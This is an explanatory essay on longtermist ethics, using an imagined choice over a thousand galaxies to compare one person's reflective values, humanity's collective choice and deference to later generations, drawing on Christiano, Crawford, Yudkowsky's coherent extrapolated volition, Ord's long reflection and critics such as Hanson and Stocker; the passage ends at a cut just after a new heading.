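# Whose values should shape the long-term future: one person's reflective judgement, humanity's collective choice and deference to later generations

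## What it means for one person to trust humanity with the future

Whose values should shape the long-term future is a question in ethics and political philosophy for anyone who might influence events thousands or millions of years from now. Should they act on the values they would hold after careful thought, or leave the choice to humanity as a whole, whether the people alive today or those who come later? Most recent writing on the question comes from philosophers and researchers sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks today.

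An imaginary case raises most of the difficulties. Suppose spacecraft can reach a thousand galaxies beyond our own, and for one year a single person controls the rules for using those galaxies. She can choose a plan that machines will carry out even if people later dislike it. She can put the matter to a vote of everyone alive. Or she can forbid permanent claims for now, so that later generations can decide.

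### The terms

The *decider* is the single reflective person who faces the question, in this case the woman who controls the galaxies for a year. Her *reflective values* are what she would value after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and thinking for as long as she wished. Today she may want to fill the galaxies with people much like herself, but a century of study might lead her to prefer kinds of minds that nobody has imagined. A year may be far too short to find out, so any plan she fixes is based on a guess about her reflective values.

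*Aggregate humanity* means all people choosing together through a procedure such as voting, bargaining or trade. In the case, it is the eight billion people who vote on what happens to the galaxies.

*Convergence* happens when people with different starting values come to hold the same values after reflection. For example, a monk, a rancher and an economist might each think for decades and then ask the decider for the same plan. A stricter notion requires people to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether most people with power would do both. The monk and the rancher could agree completely about the best use of a galaxy and still not meet the stricter standard, because each might prefer to keep a galaxy for their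 own family.

*Lock-in* happens when an outcome or a set of values becomes so entrenched that later people cannot change it. If the owner of a star system can defend it forever, whoever receives the galaxies in the decider's year keeps them. MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that this definition leaves out rulers who could change course at any time but never will. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which is based on uncertainty. Before lock-in, it is unclear how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance.

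*Deference* means leaving a decision to others, either because one expects them to choose well or because the decision is theirs to make. The decider defers both when she calls the vote and when she leaves the galaxies alone for later generations. Leaving the galaxies alone has *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open so that people can make it later with better information. The most ambitious proposal for keeping choices open is the *long reflection*, a period, once the risk of extinction is very low, in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. Its proponents have suggested lengths from centuries to a million years, according to the EA Forum entry *Long reflection*.

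How the decider can judge her plan also depends on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. If there are, as moral realism holds, her plan could be a mistake even though it follows perfectly from her reflective values. If there are none, as moral antirealism holds, she can measure a plan only against what somebody values, or would value after reflection.

Much of the discussion can go ahead without settling whether moral realism or antirealism is true. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

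### Two kinds of trust

When the decider says that she trusts humanity, she might mean that she expects people to choose well. She might instead mean that the galaxies belong to everyone, so everyone is entitled to make the choice together, even if they choose badly. The first kind of trust is a prediction, like a passenger's trust in a pilot, which ends when the passenger learns that the pilot is drunk. The second is more like a doctor's acceptance of a competent adult's refusal of treatment. The doctor may not operate, even if she is certain that the refusal is a mistake.

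Trusting humanity with the future can mean predicting that it will choose well or believing that it is entitled to choose. The difference matters when a reliable forecast is available. Suppose someone who could decide the future herself plans to leave it to a vote, then learns that the vote will go badly. If her trust was a prediction, the forecast removes it. If it rested on entitlement, the news is sad but gives her no new authority over the future. Or suppose the forecast is that a committee of twelve would choose superbly. If only prediction counts, that is an excellent reason to let the committee decide, but someone who cares about entitlement will also want to know what gives it the right to do so.

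Much of the literature is only about prediction. MacAskill, for example, sets aside in a footnote whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good result. That is a reasonable way to limit a long inquiry, but a reader who believes that the choice belongs to everyone can accept every estimate in such work and still not know whether the decider may act on them.

### Three gaps between one person and everyone

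The decider might expect the vote to disappoint her for any of three reasons, each of which can occur without the others. People may have different values from hers. They may share her values, but the voting procedure may lose something when it combines them. Or they may vote without thinking first.

People's values may still differ after everyone has reflected as long as they like. In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare hedonists, who think a life goes well when it feels good, with people who think a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. Both groups favour curing diseases, so today they look like allies. But if each had a galaxy and the technology to design minds, the hedonists might move towards an undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any wants remain, and the other group might consider that galaxy close to worthless.

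Suppose instead that the decider's values match the voters' on average. Sixty per cent of voters want the galaxies left wild and forty per cent want them settled. The decider feels both pulls in the same proportions, and if she chose alone she would leave six hundred galaxies wild and settle four hundred. A majority vote would leave all thousand wild. Unlike a person weighing her own conflicting concerns, a group needs a rule for weighing them, and the rule affects the answer. Bargaining might do better than the vote. If those who want wilderness care mainly about the nearest galaxies, they could let the other side settle the distant ones in return for a promise to leave the near ones alone. This would be a *moral trade*, an exchange between people with different moral views that each side thinks makes the world better.

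The Forethought essay describes several more ways the procedure can matter. Voters may use their ballots to show which group they belong to. A system built to give everyone what they want can reach a different result from one built to pool everyone's best guesses about what is right. Timing also matters, because people who bargain while still short of ordinary comforts may be content to receive them, whereas the same people, once very rich, may want galaxies. What each side can get from a bargain also depends on what would happen if the talks failed.

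The decider may also reflect for longer than the voters. They might share her starting values, and she might have no complaint about the voting system, but they have an evening to think about the question and she has a year. Extra time would close this gap only if people wanted to use it and were willing to accept the conclusions they reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would be. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money differently, perhaps because they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but they buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find open-ended reflection about the good senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their own more reflective self as alien. They have no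 survey evidence for this, but it sounds roughly right.

The decider is reflective by definition, but a real person with that much power might be less reflective than the rest of humanity. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that a dictator would be less likely to reflect at length, because moral progress often depends on open debate and a dictator never has to listen to opposing views.

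The remedy depends on which gap is responsible. A better voting system won't help if people haven't thought enough about their values, and postponing the vote to give them time won't fix a bad voting system. If values still differ after everyone has thought hard, neither remedy removes the difference, and the decider has to hope that trade is possible.

### The value share

To compare her options, the decider needs to estimate how much she would lose by deferring. The *value share* of a way of choosing is the fraction of the best attainable value that she expects it to reach, judged by her reflective values. Suppose the best attainable use of the galaxies is worth 100 units to her, and her own plan would achieve it. If she expects the vote to produce 10 units, the vote's value share is 10/100, or 0.1.

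An expectation of 10 units can hide a good deal. She might be sure of getting a future worth 10. Or she might see a 20 per cent chance that the vote does as well as her plan (100 units), a 70 per cent chance that it achieves nothing, and a 10 per cent chance that it turns out as bad as her plan is good (−100 units):

0.2 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 10

The share is again 0.1. If the chance of the terrible outcome rises to 30 per cent and the chance of nothing falls to 50 per cent, the share becomes −0.1. She would then rather the galaxies stayed empty than humanity voted on them.

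The vote's share also depends on the baseline. A plan that she drew up in one hurried year might achieve only 50 of the 100 units attainable. If the vote is a tenth as good as that plan, it is worth 5 units, which is 0.1 of her plan's value and 0.05 of the best attainable.

Published estimates differ in what they compare the future with. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, guessed that a successfully bargained mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be worse than his own values, as judged by his own values, by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". The factor of 10 gives the figure of 0.1. MacAskill compares the future with the best feasible one, which he defines as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, and he now says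 5 to 10 per cent. In a pessimistic scenario in the Forethought essay, hardly anyone converges with anyone else, and the future is assumed to be on track for one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if "you" held all the power.

Nobody measured these numbers. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because so many unknown factors will interact to produce it. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of anyone's estimate. The value share is still useful for stating exactly what two people disagree about.

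The figure for the same outcome also depends on who is judging. Suppose the vote settles one hundred galaxies with happy people and leaves nine hundred untouched. A decider who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good, which is roughly Christiano's view, and who would have settled all thousand, would give this outcome 0.1. If she had wanted every galaxy left wild, she would give it about 0.9. If she thought a few flourishing galaxies achieve nearly everything worth achieving, the figure would be close to 1. If she believed the settled galaxies would contain enough suffering to outweigh the happiness, and saw no value in the empty ones, it would be negative.

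So a share of 0.1 measures the distance between one person's values and the outcome. It does not show that humanity has chosen foolishly. A neighbour with different values could do the same calculation for her plan and also get 0.1. A realist can add that one of the two is nearer the truth, but the calculation doesn't show which.

### Why the question arises now

For most of history this question would have had no practical importance, since nobody could lock anything in for a million years. The people who raise it now think that may soon change. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first allocation could last indefinitely,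 whether they went to the first arrivals, to the highest bidders or according to some principled scheme. He reckons that only minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is one philosopher's judgement, and he acknowledges the objection that civilisation has been in constant flux so far. But people are already discussing smaller versions of the decider's choice. On a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space.

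### Five positions

Christiano thinks humanity's joint choice, after successful bargaining, would be close enough to the decider's own that she would be fairly content with it. Supporters of a long reflection would have her leave the use of the galaxies undecided, so that later and better-informed generations can decide. A much bleaker position, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *An even deeper atheism* without endorsing it, is that she would lose almost everything she values if someone with even slightly different values had enough power to pursue them, so she can trust only herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the most promise in dividing the future among people with rival values, who can then trade. A final position is that she has no right to decide alone, however good her plan may be.

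## The case that humanity's joint choice would come close to one's own

The decider would lose little by giving up control of the galaxies if other people, after bargaining with one another, wanted roughly what she wants. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2013 that they would. His essay is short and he hedges nearly every step, but people still dispute it.

### Bargainers and altruists

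Christiano begins *Why might the future be good?* with two stories people tell about how the future could be good. In one, ordinary self-interested people make the decisions, bargaining for good lives and building a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values much like Christiano's and use whatever influence they have to make the world good. People who believe the first story will want to keep society running smoothly, with effective governments and efficient markets, while those who believe the second will care more about what future people value and whether the altruists among them have any power.

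Christiano's argument relies mostly on altruists. He thinks more happy people make a better world, but self-interest gives nobody a reason to create as many as they could or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives. Self-interested bargainers might fill the galaxies with machines that experience nothing, or with minds that crave survival and feel no joy, and see no need to change anything. He suspects that altruists with only 1 per cent of the world's resources would still produce most of the world's value.

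In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse are also doubtful about self-interest. They admit that it has made humanity vastly richer, although hardly anyone set out to enrich the whole world. But trade enriches the people who take part in it. It does nothing for happy people who could exist but don't, and it may be bad for digital servants whose owners create them because they are useful. So a decider whose values resemble Christiano's needs to know how many altruists there will be and how much they will control.

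### Why patient people might inherit the future

Christiano thinks many people are wrong to expect competition to breed selfishness. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and her neighbour wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spent everything on good works today, he would expand unopposed. So she will gather resources too, or organise others to stop him, and create the happy people later. Both of them have to survive and grow first, so competition favours neither.

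History hasn't looked much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so an organisation that values growth for its own sake tends to outgrow one that pursues growth as a means to something else. The second is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire from the general population, so its staff slowly shift it back towards what most people care about. Christiano expects machine intelligence to change this by letting people choose the values of their successors.

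Selection would then favour patient people. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Someone who cares what government will be like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win this year. Christiano concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who cared today about what happens then, and preferences about one's own comfort will mostly have died out.

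A commenter asked Christiano whether people would manage to build machines with stable, altruistic values before competition changed people's own values. He conceded that he hadn't addressed this, and put the probability that they would at between 50 and 90 per cent.

### The factor of ten

Patience alone doesn't show that people's values are close to one's own, since a dynasty could plan a million years ahead in order to build monuments to itself. So Christiano also needs a claim about what people want for the distant future. He admits he isn't well equipped to establish one, because most of his evidence comes from academics and intellectuals.

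He has noticed that when people think about the far future, they tend to reach judgements that others would praise, even when nobody will hold them to account. Most people want to act on their more enlightened preferences and dislike the idea of locking in hasty ones. Favouritism also does less damage than one might expect. Patriots who want their compatriots to flourish still want people to flourish, and they rarely ask for a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. People also seem to care about a wider circle once they have met their own basic needs.

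From these observations, Christiano guesses that a successful bargain would be perhaps 10 times worse than following his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. By his way of counting, a factor of 10 would mean that a hundred of the thousand galaxies are used as he would wish, and a factor of 1,000 would mean that only one is. The estimate covers only what people want for the long term, not how they would vote today.

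Christiano may not mind some of the remaining gap. He accepts that all his values are accidents, but he minds some accidents more than others. He is happier to stand by values that come from his biology than those that come from his childhood, and least happy to stand by those that depend on his current blood sugar. Other people share most of his biology but not his childhood, so the more he discounts the accidents he minds, the closer his remaining values come to what everyone else wants. He also has strong intuitions about reciprocity, which make him more supportive of his peers' values.

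The decider could reason in the same way. Suppose she grew up by the sea and would fill half the galaxies with ocean worlds. If she comes to see this preference as an accident of upbringing, she loses less than she thought when a vote ignores oceans. But if she still wants them after a century of reflection, the loss is as large as it first seemed. Christiano reports his own intuition here and doesn't argue that everyone should share it.

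### What MacAskill's estimate measures

MacAskill's current estimate of 5 to 10 per cent may not be independent support for the factor of 10. In his book *What We Owe The Future*, his estimate was under 1 per cent. He raised it to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of the arguments that he and Moorhouse later set out in the Forethought essay, then lowered it slightly after analysing them in more depth.

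But the two figures have different baselines, and they also cover different outcomes. Christiano considers only a successful bargain, whereas MacAskill averages over everything that might happen if humanity survives, including dictatorships and bargains that fail. Suppose Christiano is right that a successful bargain is worth a tenth of his own choice, and suppose for simplicity that his own choice would be the best feasible one. If bargaining has an even chance of succeeding, and the future is worthless when it fails, the expected value is

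0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

This is the bottom of MacAskill's range. But a 10 per cent chance of a successful bargain worth half of the best future also gives 0.05, so MacAskill's figure can't confirm Christiano's. Christiano's figure is more useful to a decider who is confident that she can set up a fair bargain and ensure it is kept, while MacAskill's is closer to what she should expect if she doesn't intervene.

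### Would great wealth make people generous?

Selection for patience might take centuries. Wealth could change behaviour faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who make decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Most people want some things for themselves and some for the world. As they get richer, they quickly satisfy their wants for themselves, because a second house adds less than the first, but they satisfy their wants for the world slowly, if at all.

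Suppose that one more dollar spent on herself is worth 100,000 divided by the dollars a woman already spends on herself each year, and that a dollar spent on others is always worth 1 to her. She then divides her income like this:

- With $100,000 a year, she spends $100,000 on herself and nothing on others.
- With $100 million a year, she spends $100,000 on herself and $99.9 million on others.

If she cared a hundred times less about others, she would start giving once her income reached $10 million a year, and she would still give away almost all of a large enough income. So even weak altruism could determine how most of the galaxies are used.

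Billionaires provide a rough test of whether people give away a larger share of their income when they are much richer, since another dollar can do very little for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that billionaires' wealth of about $16 trillion earns a real return of 5 per cent, or $800 billion a year. They put billionaires' giving at about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of that income. They call this weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly increase the fraction people give.

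This evidence is weak. The income figure is an assumption, and a patient altruist would invest now and give later, as Christiano's argument predicts, so low giving this year is compatible with a great deal of altruism eventually. But anyone who thinks wealth reliably makes people generous has to explain why this has happened so little among the richest people alive. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that within rich countries, the wealthy may even give a smaller share of their money than others do.

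Another problem for the argument, which no data on billionaires could resolve, is that some selfish wants never run out. A person might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want a larger galactic art installation than a rival's. As people get richer, they spend more on whatever they tire of most slowly, which might not be altruism. Selection for patience might not favour altruism either, because people can be extremely patient in pursuing selfish goals.

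### Three attacks on Christiano's argument

Neil Crawford criticises Christiano's argument in *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. He identifies three premises in the argument and rejects them all: that people who care most about the distant future will have outsized influence over it, that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, and that the future will be good if people with good values have that influence.

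Crawford points out that good people in charge might still fail to produce a good future. They might fail to give AI their own values, give it values they would reject on reflection, or end up in a disastrous conflict with aliens. These are real dangers, but the decider would also face them if she acted alone. So although they lower the value of the future compared with the best feasible one, which is MacAskill's measure, they have much less effect on how humanity's choice compares with hers, which is what Christiano was estimating.

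On influence, Crawford argues that careful altruists hesitate to take drastic and irreversible steps because they know how much is at stake and how little they can predict, and suspect that they may be wrong about their own values. People with short-term goals hesitate less and can change the distant future without meaning to. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

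A defender of Christiano can answer that patient people don't need drastic steps because they can save, raise children and wait. That is a good reply if they have centuries, but if somebody can lock in an outcome this century, patient people may still be saving when it happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about timing. In the decider's case, the vote takes place within a year, among people who haven't been through a thousand years of selection for patience. Crawford's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the patience argument to support a vote now.

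His best objection concerns values. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have cared a great deal about the long-term future, and an impression of humanity drawn from academics and intellectuals probably leaves most such people out. To show what they could do, Crawford borrows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the fraction of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average. Suppose altruists who share Christiano's values begin as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists reach 10 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. Crawford also writes that a rate of 1.1 would bring them to 5 per cent within seven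 years, but his equation gives about seventeen. If there are also fanatics, who begin as 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8, the altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

The winner in this model depends on the rates chosen, so the model can't show that fanatics will prevail. Crawford doesn't claim that it does, and he thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would stay ahead permanently. He also constructs a case that supports Christiano's view. Ten fanatical groups each begin with 9.5 per cent of the population, and the altruists begin with 5 per cent. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8, while the altruists always spread at 1.5. Some fanatics are always spreading faster than the altruists, but the altruists come to outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical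 group averages only 0.92.

That seems closer to how fanatical movements have behaved. By Crawford's own account, they spread fastest in times of fear and uncertainty, and those times pass. But fanatics are also more willing to seize power by force, and if lock-in is possible, one surge may be enough for them to make their control permanent.

Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident of a good future. Christiano could accept much of this, since he never claimed to be 90 per cent sure and a bargain can still work with a few fanatics. Suppose people who share the decider's values get a hundred galaxies and fanatics get fifty. If the fanatics build things that are merely worthless to her, she still has the value of the hundred. If they fill their galaxies with suffering, and each one is twice as bad as one of hers is good, the total is 100 − 2 × 50 = 0. Crawford's objection therefore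 weakens Christiano's estimate most if some people want things the decider would find terrible, and much less if they only want things she would find pointless.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Perhaps a fanatic's present wishes are the wrong ones to count. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the builders of an overwhelmingly powerful AI should have it work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helpful person gives him box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's terms, is what he would choose if he knew better, and *extrapolation* is the process of working that out.

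In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would model everyone alive and work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The model must include growing up together because people change one another's minds. Extrapolation can also overrule a sincere decision. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and believes he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

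When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a mild, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. Where extrapolated wishes scatter, the AI leaves the choice for people to make later. If they scatter on every question, it shuts down safely instead of guessing.

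Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules required so much agreement that humanity would find it too hard to replace them with better ones. He wanted the extrapolation mainly as a starting point for finding out what arrangement people would choose next, which might be nothing like the one he had described.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for not simply using his own values. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Neither side would accept advice to adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, extrapolate them, and include everyone else. He decided to follow the advice he would give them. His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes a similar point with the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed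 their AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle. He also thought that the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI.

The decider might be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust a plan she drew up in a year. It is a much weaker reason to distrust her reflective values, because they already include the learning and thinking that Yudkowsky wants the AI to simulate. If she could be sure of those values, only his concerns about fairness and conflict would remain, and neither implies that the joint choice would be close to hers.

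Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's joint choice would be a good one. He argued that hatreds between peoples tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But he took seriously the possibility that 80 per cent of people would still be selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by allowing it. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten. At most he would appoint a "Last Judge", one person who could look at the result and stop it but not alter it.

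The later restatement contains a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would approve the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. A second rejection ends the attempt. This gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deserve no larger vote. Yudkowsky defends the veto by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

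In 2023 he added a note conceding a problem that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of setting up the bargain. Under that method, each side compares any offer with what it could expect if a random participant became dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the others would create heaven, they value the random draw at

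0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99 per cent who want what the decider wants would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, than a random dictator. The other 1 per cent can therefore demand every galaxy in return for leaving the rest alone, and the value share of the bargain falls to zero. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

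## The case for leaving the decision to later generations

Nobody can be sure that they have found every bad bargaining rule. This is one reason for the decider to leave the choice about the galaxies to later generations, who will have had much longer to think.

### The long reflection

The best-known version of this idea comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He asks what humanity would do if it acted as a single agent pursuing its long-term interests, and he answers with three phases. Humanity first reaches *existential security*, where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential.

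A risk has to be tiny to be harmless over such long periods. *What is existential security?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that even a very low annual risk practically guarantees a catastrophe eventually if it never falls. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of getting through a 10,000-year reflection is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

At 1 in a million each year, the chance is 0.99.

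Ord, as quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), asks humanity to delay any step that could lock in large parts of the future until it is confident about the broad shape of what it wants. Humanity wouldn't have to settle every moral question first. Ord's examples of such steps are genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gives spreading to the stars as its example.

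*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces extracts from two interviews in which MacAskill described his version of the idea. In one, he imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggests perhaps a million years. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, so MacAskill thinks we are probably making moral mistakes just as bad. While people look for these mistakes, he wants them to commit to as little as possible, without settling even on one method of moral reasoning. They would pursue things that seem good on almost any view, such as understanding the world better and becoming more able to empathise. He thinks it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. The systems could offer arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first.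 If some disagreements proved permanent, people might compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and part to pure bliss.

MacAskill thinks the delay would sacrifice little of the future's value. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. If the future's value is proportional to its length, even a million-year wait would lose only 0.1 per cent of the value of a billion-year future. A commenter on Stefan Schubert's post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that it is worth taking millennia to reduce existential risk by a couple of percentage points. Building a superintelligent AI with the values of 2025 might be a catastrophe by the standards of later people, so Bostrom's reasoning also supports waiting before building one.

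### Passing the choice on

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He expects that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will have to use it to stop others from destroying the world. People object that this would give a small group too much control, and Soares agrees that such a group must not directly decide how the future goes. He argues that it should end the immediate danger, then pass the question of how to use the universe to a healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

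One argument against an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on the long-term future is that it would lock in the opinions of one moment. If the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, we would think it a tragedy, and later generations would probably feel the same about ours.

Soares says little about what the healthy process would be. He avoids discussing coherent extrapolated volition because, in his experience, people mistake it for one more political faction's plan. But he is optimistic that people will find a good process, because they will have time to study the question once nobody can destroy the world. He also thinks a team competent enough to end the danger would probably see why it shouldn't impose its own views.

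The second reason is weak because Soares bases it partly on the alignment researchers he knows, and the people who end up with the power may be very different. A commenter adds that planning for a small group to act alone is dangerous, and that states can agree faster than Soares and his supporters assume. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it in 1972.

Soares would expect to lose very little by passing the choice on. He guesses that extrapolating his own wishes and extrapolating all of humanity's would probably lead to the same result, or nearly so. Christiano's factor of 10 implies a far greater loss. Soares expects a smaller one because he cares about humanity's ability to choose its own future, so he thinks his extrapolated self might simply let humanity decide. Someone who shares this concern could get much of what she wants even if people filled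 the galaxies with things she would never have chosen. Soares's reasoning offers no reassurance to someone who only wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't care who makes the choice.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Beyond Maxipok*, calls his version of the healthy process *good reflective governance*. He thinks Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, is not enough, because a great future almost certainly needs a good reflective process to steer towards it. People can work today to put the world in a position to enter such a process. But nobody yet understands what the process requires, so he thinks they should not commit to a particular version.

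Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), avoids the term "long reflection" because people may have to keep reflecting into the deep future as new and perhaps local questions arise, so there may never be a separate phase of reflection. In a companion post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt writes of entering the "basin" of good reflective governance, which suggests that a society that starts out reflecting tolerably well will get better at it. This aim is more modest than Ord's second phase, and several objections to the long reflection apply less strongly to it.

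### Removing the danger may already decide the question

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity can finish Ord's first phase before starting the second. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to have either is exactly the kind of question the reflection was meant for. Human enhancement raises the same problem. MacAskill hopes that the people who reflect will be far more intelligent than we are, yet whether to alter human minds is one of the main things they would have to decide.

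The EA Forum entry on the long reflection takes the objection further, suggesting that if people constantly have to trade safety against keeping options open, it may make no sense to picture two separate stages in sequence.

Ord guesses that existential security would take only a bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone else. If he is right, people can choose safety measures that their successors could undo. A treaty that lapses after fifty years leaves later generations with more choices than a permanent world police force does. I think Stocker is right that humanity can't neatly finish dealing with danger before it begins to think. But Cotton-Barratt's proposal requires only that people choose the reversible way of reducing a risk when there is one, and they can still do that.

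### Enforcing the wait

Whoever broke the ban first might gain a galaxy. Stocker argues that the more likely a breach seems, the less reason people have to keep waiting. If the chance that somebody breaks the ban is only 1 per cent a year, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand.

Stocker also doubts that people would accept the sacrifice. During a 10,000-year reflection, some 500 generations would have to give up gains of their own for people further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Much longer lives would help, because most of those who waited might live to see the end, but people would also have to decide during the reflection whether to extend life that far. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone wait.

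Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change would mean controlling far more than weapons and spacecraft. Many small choices are correlated across people and time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Nobody decided that the world's cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them now would be ruinously expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics. Hanson says this really would deserve the name "world government". Ord is wary of a world with a single point of control, because it might lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. If Hanson is right, Ord's proposal can't both prevent gradual irreversible change and keep international rules to a bare minimum.

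A commenter on Schubert's post suggested a looser rule, under which people could make changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as a core of truth-seeking guided the long-term direction and every change remained reversible in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility is only a matter of how much effort it would take to undo a change. If the rule allows for enough effort, it is unclear whether anything short of total extinction is ever irreversible.

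That is a good reply to a rule about change in general, but the galaxies are an easier case. If MacAskill is right about how easy star systems are to defend, a claim to one is permanent in a way that a city's road network isn't. The decider could ban such claims without restricting most of life, whereas Ord's reflection would also have to restrict what people do to their own biology. Hanson accepts that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The decider would still need somebody with the power to stop every launch, and whoever had that power might decide to take the galaxies.

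### What the wait would do to people

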